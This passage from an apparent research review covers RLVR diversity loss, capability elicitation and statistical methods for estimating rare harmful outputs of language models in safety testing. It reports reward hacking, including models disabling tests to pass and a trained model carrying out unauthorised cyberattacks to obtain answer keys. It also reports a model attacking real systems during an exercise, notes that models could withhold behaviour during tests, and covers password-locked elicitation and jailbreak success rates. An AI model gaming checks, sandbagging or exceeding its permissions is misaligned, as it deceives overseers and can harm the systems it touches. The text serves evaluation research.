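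They then followed the instructions' effects through RLVR. Let $u_0$ and $u_t$ be how often the model uses a strategy without being told to, before and after training, and let $g_0$ be how often it used the strategy on instruction before training. The share of the strategy that the model has absorbed into its ordinary behaviour is

$$\iota=\frac{u_t-u_0}{g_0-u_0}$$

If a model used geometry in 10% of its ordinary answers and 60% of its instructed ones, and training raises the ordinary figure to 35%, then $\iota$ is 0.5. The instruction has less effect here because the model already uses geometry more often. But the instruction can also stop working while the ordinary figure stays at 10%, and then geometry is harder to elicit with or without the instruction. *The Model Knows Another Way* reports both patterns in standard RLVR.

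Huang and colleagues also found that distinct strategies became increasingly hard to elicit by prompting in runs that eventually collapsed. Prompting is an easy way to look for suppressed strategies, but a failed prompt late in training is poor evidence that the model never had the strategy, because an earlier checkpoint may still use it when prompted.

### Averaging early and late checkpoints

If an early checkpoint has more variety and a late one more accuracy, averaging their parameters might keep some of both. Dang and colleagues tried this with models undergoing supervised fine-tuning on mathematics:

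$$w=\tfrac12\,w_{\text{early}}+\tfrac12\,w_{\text{late}}$$

As fine-tuning went on, unaveraged checkpoints improved at pass@1 but soon got worse at pass@k, while averaged models improved at both. Averaging recovered almost all of the lost pass@k, and the unaveraged models could not match the final averaged model at any temperature between 0.7 and 1.6. Averaged models were also better starting points for GRPO.

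To explain the difference, Dang and colleagues separate a model's average error from how unevenly the errors fall across problems. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@2 of 75%. A model that solves one 90% of the time and the other 10% has the same pass@1, but its pass@2 is only 59%. Fine-tuning tends to push success rates towards these extremes. A higher temperature evens them out but causes more errors, while averaging reduced both the unevenness and the average error.

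Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *Correctness vs Efficiency* that averaging works on RLVR checkpoints. They averaged a GRPO model with one trained to succeed within eight attempts, using different proportions. On 454 programming problems, five averaged models with 200 attempts each solved, between them, 3.5 percentage points more (about 16 problems) than either original model did with 1,000 attempts. On the hard problems, the advantage was 5.4 points.

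These two models had both been through reinforcement learning, so the gain shows that they had complementary solutions. It does not show that averaging restored what RLVR had removed. Zheng and colleagues treat this experiment only as supporting evidence, since the two models also differed in how far training had gone. The direct test would average a model from before RLVR with its trained version and count how many of the lost problems the averaged model can solve.

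### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Another approach leaves the trained model aside and tries to get its first-attempt accuracy from the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do this by drawing from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution over complete answers:

$$\pi_\alpha(y)\propto p(y)^\alpha$$

They use $\alpha=4$. Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time, without accounting for the answers each token can lead to. Suppose the opening token A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha=2$, the sharpened distribution gives A a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$ and B a weight of $3\times0.2^2=0.12$, so A is more likely. A temperature of ½ squares the total probability of each opening token, giving A a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$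 and B a weight of $0.6^2=0.36$, so B is more likely.

Nobody can sum over every possible answer to draw from $\pi_\alpha$ exactly, so the algorithm approximates it by repeated rewriting:

1. The base model extends the text by a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of ¼.
2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
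3. The new version $y'$ replaces the old version $y$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y')^\alpha\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$
where $q$ is the probability of proposing one version from the other.
4. After ten proposed rewrites, the algorithm moves on to the next block.

It needs no reward, checker or training data. The table gives first-attempt accuracy as a percentage. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics.

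| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
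| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, sharpened sampling came within 4 points of GRPO for both Qwen models, but low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained. The large win over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi is weak evidence for sharpened sampling, because GRPO made Phi worse than its base model there. The two Qwen base models also have identical scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error.

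Rewriting multiplies the number of generated tokens by about $NT/4B$, where $N$ is the number of rewrites per block, $T$ the answer's length and $B$ the block size. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, this means generating 8.84 times as many tokens as usual. With the same settings, a 6,500-token answer would require about 85 times as many as usual. Karan and Du compare the computation to one epoch of GRPO, but a developer trains the model once and must run this method for every answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy with a method that is 7 to 40 times faster.

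The approach worked less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that it gained 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but RLVR was still 8 to 12 points ahead. On AIME it brought no consistent gain, and more answers ended in repetition or without a result.

It is also unsuited to finding rare solutions. If a correct answer is a tenth as probable as a wrong one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it a ten-thousandth as probable. On MATH500, Karan and Du found that the method's pass@k stayed above GRPO's and converged with the base model's as $k$ grew, so it preserved coverage better than GRPO training did but didn't extend it beyond the base model's. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the method on MATH500, it solved 400 of the 500 problems within eight attempts, while ordinary sampling solved 408.

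### The model that gives the highest score

No single model scores highest at every number of attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested base and GRPO models, and a hybrid of the two, on the 120 AIME problems. The hybrid samples from the base model but takes the GRPO model's choice wherever the two disagree about the most likely next token, which happens at about 4% of positions. The table gives pass@k in percentages.

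| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

Testing only the 4-billion-parameter base model would underestimate the trained model's first-attempt success rate by half. The GRPO model alone would put the 256-attempt ceiling at 61%, although someone with both sets of weights could reach about 67% by combining them. The hybrid's lead is statistically clear over the GRPO model but not quite over the base model. The hybrid also uses more compute per attempt, because it runs both models at every step. Choosing one model per answer, usually the GRPO model, gave no such benefit. Giving each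 model a full set of attempts still solves more problems than testing one alone, because each usually solves some that the other misses.

The number that matters depends on who might misuse or rely on the model. A customer using it through an online service can change the prompt and perhaps the temperature. The developer can also use every checkpoint and train the model further. Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them and, if the developer also released the base model, combine the two.

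It also depends on whether that person can recognise a success. An intruder usually knows at once whether an attack on a computer system has worked, so pass@k at a large $k$ is a realistic measure. In biology, checking one proposal may take weeks of laboratory work, so accuracy over the first few attempts is more relevant. Programming falls in between. When Zheng and colleagues filtered 250 candidate programs with public tests and submitted only one, a pool of checkpoints still beat the best single checkpoint, but by about 2 points rather than 3.3.

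### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden or dangerous abilities

Evaluators had a related problem before RLVR was common. A model might have abilities it didn't show in tests, and they couldn't tell whether an elicitation method had found them all. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoids this problem by hiding a known ability. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password, and a weak model's answers otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Training also included wrong passwords, so that only the right one would unlock the strong answers.

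Evaluators can then try to recover the strong performance without the password and compare the result with the model's performance when given the password. In one respect, this is easier than recovering a strategy lost in RLVR, because the right prompt still produces the locked model's full ability. There may be no such prompt for a strategy that training made rare.

OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate the risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they used reinforcement learning with web browsing on tasks related to threat creation. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

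The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the "High" risk level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers concluded the larger model was also below "High", and that another open model already matched or nearly matched the larger model's scores on most of the biology evaluations.

This is much closer to a worst case than prompting the released model. But the elicitation also used reinforcement learning, which on mathematics often raises first-attempt success while making some solutions rarer. If the same happens on dangerous tasks, a fine-tuned model could fail on a few that the untuned one would occasionally solve. Evaluators should therefore test the earlier models as well as the fine-tuned one.

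### A test design

These results suggest a capability test that samples several checkpoints, reports whole pass@k curves, states its budget and includes a fine-tuned model. The evidence is stronger for some of these parts than for others, and much of it comes from math tasks.

| Part of the test | Support from experiments | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Base, intermediate and final checkpoints | Checkpoints solve different problems in mathematics and programming | Dangerous tasks show similar differences |
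| Pass@k from one attempt to the largest realistic number | The leading model changes with k in mathematics, programming and vision | Where the curves cross on long tasks with tools |
| Several prompts, including named strategies | Prompts rescue failed mathematics problems | Prompts do the same on long tasks with tools |
| A fine-tuned model | Lost facts and skills return, and OpenAI applied the method to biology and cybersecurity | Brief fine-tuning restores strategies that RLVR made rare |

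The curve has to cover enough attempts to capture rare solutions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models at up to 10 attempts and found no consistent collapse in diversity. That finding is fair for common solutions, but many of the published crossings between curves for starting and RL-trained models occur at tens or hundreds of attempts. A stated budget should include the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools and any fine-tuning data, since each can change which model looks more capable.

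Splitting a fixed budget of attempts across checkpoints can raise or lower the chance of seeing a success. Suppose the final model solves a task 0.1% of the time and an earlier checkpoint solves it 2% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 18% with 200 attempts on the final model and 88% with 100 attempts on each. If instead the final model succeeds 1% of the time and the earlier one never does, splitting the attempts lowers the chance from 87% to 63%. Evaluators could run a small pilot on separate tasks to decide how to divide the budget, since choosing the best combination on the test tasks themselves would inflate the score. When Zheng and colleagues chose a pool of checkpoints on one set of programming problems and tested it on a newer set, the pool helped only with large budgets, and a pool chosen on the newer set did better.

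## What does the loss mean for safety tests that sample for rare behaviour?

Training that makes a harmful behaviour rarer makes the model safer, but it also makes the behaviour harder to find. A test with a fixed number of samples can fail to distinguish a model that never misbehaves from one that will misbehave a hundred times in ordinary use. Researchers can estimate some rates that are too low to measure by direct sampling, but each estimate applies to one checkpoint and one set of prompts. Further reinforcement learning can change the rate by orders of magnitude in either direction.

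### What a clean result shows

Suppose a model gives a bad output with probability $p$ on each attempt. As in the pass@k formula, the chance that $n$ attempts all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

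If a thousand samples contain no bad outputs, the rate of bad outputs is probably below 0.3%. That still allows up to 30,000 bad outputs in ten million uses.

Now suppose training cuts a behaviour's rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1,000 samples reveal the behaviour | 63% | 1% |
| Samples needed for a 95% chance of revealing it | about 3,000 | about 300,000 |
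| Expected cases in ten million uses | 10,000 | 100 |

Passing the 1,000-sample test is weak evidence that training worked. The model would pass 37% of the time before training and 99% of the time after it, so a pass is only 2.7 times as likely at the lower rate.

The bound assumes that attempts are independent, an assumption that often fails for agents with memory. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could find a hidden way to cheat. Once a model cheated, it almost always cheated again. If 20 such runs contained no cheating, it would be safer to count them as 20 trials than as 200. Twenty trials put the upper bound at about 14% of runs, while 200 independent trials would put it at 1.5% of games.

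The bound also assumes that the judge catches every bad output. If it catches half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

### Asking for the same harmful thing 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A fine-tuned language model judged the answers. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

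| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models also changed with the number of attempts, as it does on mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request but less safe after 1,000.

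Some of these harmful answers could be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to 63% of requests even if the model always refused. But the same error rate would have put Olmo well above 17.9%, which limits how much these mistakes can explain, unless the judge makes fewer of them on Olmo's refusals than on Llama's.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a smaller test, in which a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. Manual inspection found at least one success for about 42% of the requests, but different evaluation procedures gave sharply different figures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that sampling more can raise an attack's success rate if one success is enough to count. Published rates are therefore comparable only if the tests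 allowed the same number of attempts.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also tried importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a vector to its internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They then sampled $k$ answers from the copy and corrected for how much more likely it was to produce them:

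$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities of answer $y_i$ under the original model and the copy, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy once in ten. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful, each with an average weight of 1/1,000, which gives the right estimate of 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original would usually contain no harmful ones.

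The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires the model's weights, and it can miss harmful answers that the copy rarely gives. If the copy produced one kind of harmful answer only once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples would miss it 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the copy with the original model. Their direct check used 10,000 samples, so it can't confirm the lowest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion.

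Even an accurate estimate may apply only to one wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 of the requests. Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% on the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical change, but a user who keeps rephrasing a question does much the same thing.

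Two newer methods avoid some of these requirements. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need the target model's weights. Eshra and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probability of severe resource consumption with as few as 200 evaluations. But a second language model helps define the distribution of prompts, so the estimates don't show how often real users would trigger the behaviour.

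*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a version of the problem in which the randomness comes from the input. It estimates how often a random input makes a model with greedy decoding output a particular token. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, and the tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls.

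Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate the probability that a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation can make an estimate without finding such an input. The better of its two versions splits the model's final internal activity on each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then combines each sample's first part with every sample's second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

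Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation when nobody can find an input that causes the behaviour. For example, it is impractical to find an input that produces a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function, but easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the recombination step treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated, which can bias the estimate.

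These experiments are very different from safety tests. Wu and Hilton note that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token, while the behaviours people worry about take many steps.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A deployed model receives far more queries than any test contains, and some of them will be more dangerous than the worst query in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's output shows the behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$

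$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten most dangerous test queries and extrapolate.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, $Q(10{,}000)$ is about 0.2% and $Q(100{,}000)$ about 1.7%. The worst of 100,000 queries would then be about 170 times as likely to produce the behaviour as the worst of 1,000.

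Jones and colleagues tested whether 100 to 1,000 queries could forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute.

| Measure | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
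| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of any bad output, from 1,000 queries, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but some forecasts were much further off than the rest, and 72% were within a factor of ten. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looking for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

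These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a model which passed a small test will probably fail at scale, but not to certify a model as safe, since a third of them were too low. The method also assumes that deployment queries resemble test queries, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when they differ. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts for unseen queries, but they split their rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the test.

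*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates over repeated attempts, assuming that success rates across harmful requests follow a Beta distribution. Under that assumption, the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded after $N$ tries shrinks roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means more requests with success rates near zero. If $\alpha=0.3$, making a hundred times as many attempts reduces that share to about a quarter of its previous value. The forecast depends heavily on success rates too small for the test to distinguish. Chen Yang's extrapolation from 256 mathematics attempts to 4,096 went wrong for the same reason.

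### When a rare behaviour earns reward

All these methods apply to a model that stays the same. Reinforcement learning could remove a rare bad behaviour, or it could stop the behaviour from appearing under ordinary prompts while a different prompt or a little fine-tuning could still bring it out. If the behaviour earns reward, reinforcement learning could also make it common.

The best-documented examples involve reward hacking, where a model gets the reward without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle in one file and the code that tests the solution in another. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could cheat by changing the numbers or making the test always pass. Of eight models trained directly with RLVR, only two learned to cheat.

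The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated. At the start of RLVR, the models still almost never cheated. During training, the cheating rate rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B. In its final evaluation with greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles, nearly always by disabling the test. It had lost variety in the usual way, but had settled on a cheating strategy.

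A test before RLVR could have found the cheating in these models only if it used enough samples, and it would have given little idea of what was coming. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show what else a forecast needs. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge, and studied 14 kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes accept, such as a lone bracket. They predicted which kind the model would exploit first from its "exposure":

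$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

The model gets about $N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$ undeserved rewards per training step, where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat p$ is how often the model gives a particular kind of wrong answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts that kind of answer. With 256 answers per step, a rate of 2% and a judge that accepts 60% of these wrong answers, the model gets about three undeserved rewards per step.

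In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. Ranking the kinds by the judge's error rate alone identified the first one exploited in 6 runs, and ranking them by the model's own rate alone did so in 2. No kind with an exposure below 1.92 became established in the main runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer is often the only rewarded one in its group and so gets a large advantage.

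Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty answers by fine-tuning, because the model gave them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even with a judge that accepted every empty answer, that rate gives an exposure below 0.03, and in runs without planting, nothing happened within 300 steps. This suggests that very rare behaviours often stay rare because training doesn't sample them. But 300 steps is only 76,800 answers. A run with ten million answers would sample a one-in-100,000 behaviour about a hundred times, far more often than most safety tests would.

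Other experiments also show that reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't always amplify rare behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack coding problems unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

Reward hacking can also bring out bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks they knew to be hackable. In their simulations, the trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks to get answer keys, which the starting checkpoint never did. Yet the trained model seemed well behaved in evaluations without a clear grader. The short account gives no rates or sample sizes, so we can't put an upper bound on how often the starting checkpoint would carry out such attacks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an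 RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on hackable coding tasks and, as its title says, reports no such severe effects.

### Do estimates carry over to the next checkpoint?

No known study has estimated the rate of a rare harmful output on one checkpoint and checked the estimate on the next. The claim that such estimates don't carry over is therefore an inference, though related experiments support it.

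A small change per training step is enough to make an estimate of a behaviour's rate useless. If training raises the odds of a behaviour by 10% per step, a rate of 1 in 100,000 becomes 12% after 100 steps. If training instead lowers the odds by 5% per step, the same starting rate falls to about 1 in 17 million after 100 steps.

The closest measurements come from reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examined 200 checkpoints from before hacking became established. Some hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on direct probes for three precursors of hacking. Twenty steps later, these hacked 37% of the time on average. Checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but scored low on the probes reached 25%. Using the current hacking rate alone to predict which group would hack more later would have given the wrong answer.

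Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found the same weakness over whole training runs. In 325 runs on coding problems with known loopholes, they recorded when at least half of the answers were hacks. A model that hacked more at the start didn't necessarily reach that point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts all affected the timing, and even runs with identical recipes gave different results.

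Their simulator does better by tracking how the sampled answers to each problem change the model's later behaviour on that problem and others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the timing of hacks under eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median timing were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. So forecasts can carry over if they model both the training and the starting rate. However, the simulator only handles hacks that a detector already recognises, and it needs earlier runs in the same environment.

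Rates can also fall again during training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe experiments at the UK AI Security Institute in which one 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack and then stopped. A test at the peak would have overestimated the final model's rate, and a test at the end would have missed the hacking.

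Results on ordinary abilities suggest that a related checkpoint is only moderately informative. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines which problems a new training run will improve. For two base models, the new run's gains correlated at 0.37 and 0.28 with those of one existing trained checkpoint. The best signal from the base model had lower correlations, 0.28 and 0.16, but even a correlation of 0.37 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

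Finished models from the same developer can differ widely too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3 with reinforcement learning, exploited them 13.9% of the time. Anthropic recreated a 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a security exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulated runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

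Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe. The behaviour occurred at a rate of 80%, so a shortage of samples can't explain why the tests missed it. The tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. A $3/n$ bound calculated from other prompts would not have applied to this exercise, however large $n$ was. All of these methods would also fail if a model deliberately withheld a behaviour during tests.

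Developers should therefore repeat rare-behaviour tests on the checkpoint they release, and also search the training transcripts, which are often a much larger sample. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the search can detect such cases, and an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed a relevant set.

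### Is losing rare bad behaviour a safety gain?

In the example at the start, training prevents 9,900 of the 10,000 expected bad outputs. For harms that add up case by case, such as insulting or misleading answers, this prevents nearly all of the harm, which is an improvement even though the rest is harder to measure.

Some evidence suggests that such gains can last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents can keep the effects of safety training when they are later trained for helpfulness, at least with DPO. Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, one of the two faults it identified in the incidents.

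The gain is smaller if a single bad output would be a disaster. Over 10,000 uses, training cuts the chance of at least one bad output from almost 100% to about 10%, but over ten million uses the chance is almost 100% both before and after training. The lower rate also gives limited protection against someone who can try repeatedly, because 100,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

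Ordinary RLVR is also not designed to remove only bad behaviours. If it narrows a model's answers to mathematics problems through interference, it could also make a rare refusal or warning disappear on prompts where the model usually complies. No experiment here measures how often that happens. The case for a safety gain is therefore stronger when training specifically penalises the bad behaviour than when the behaviour has merely become too rare to show up in a test.
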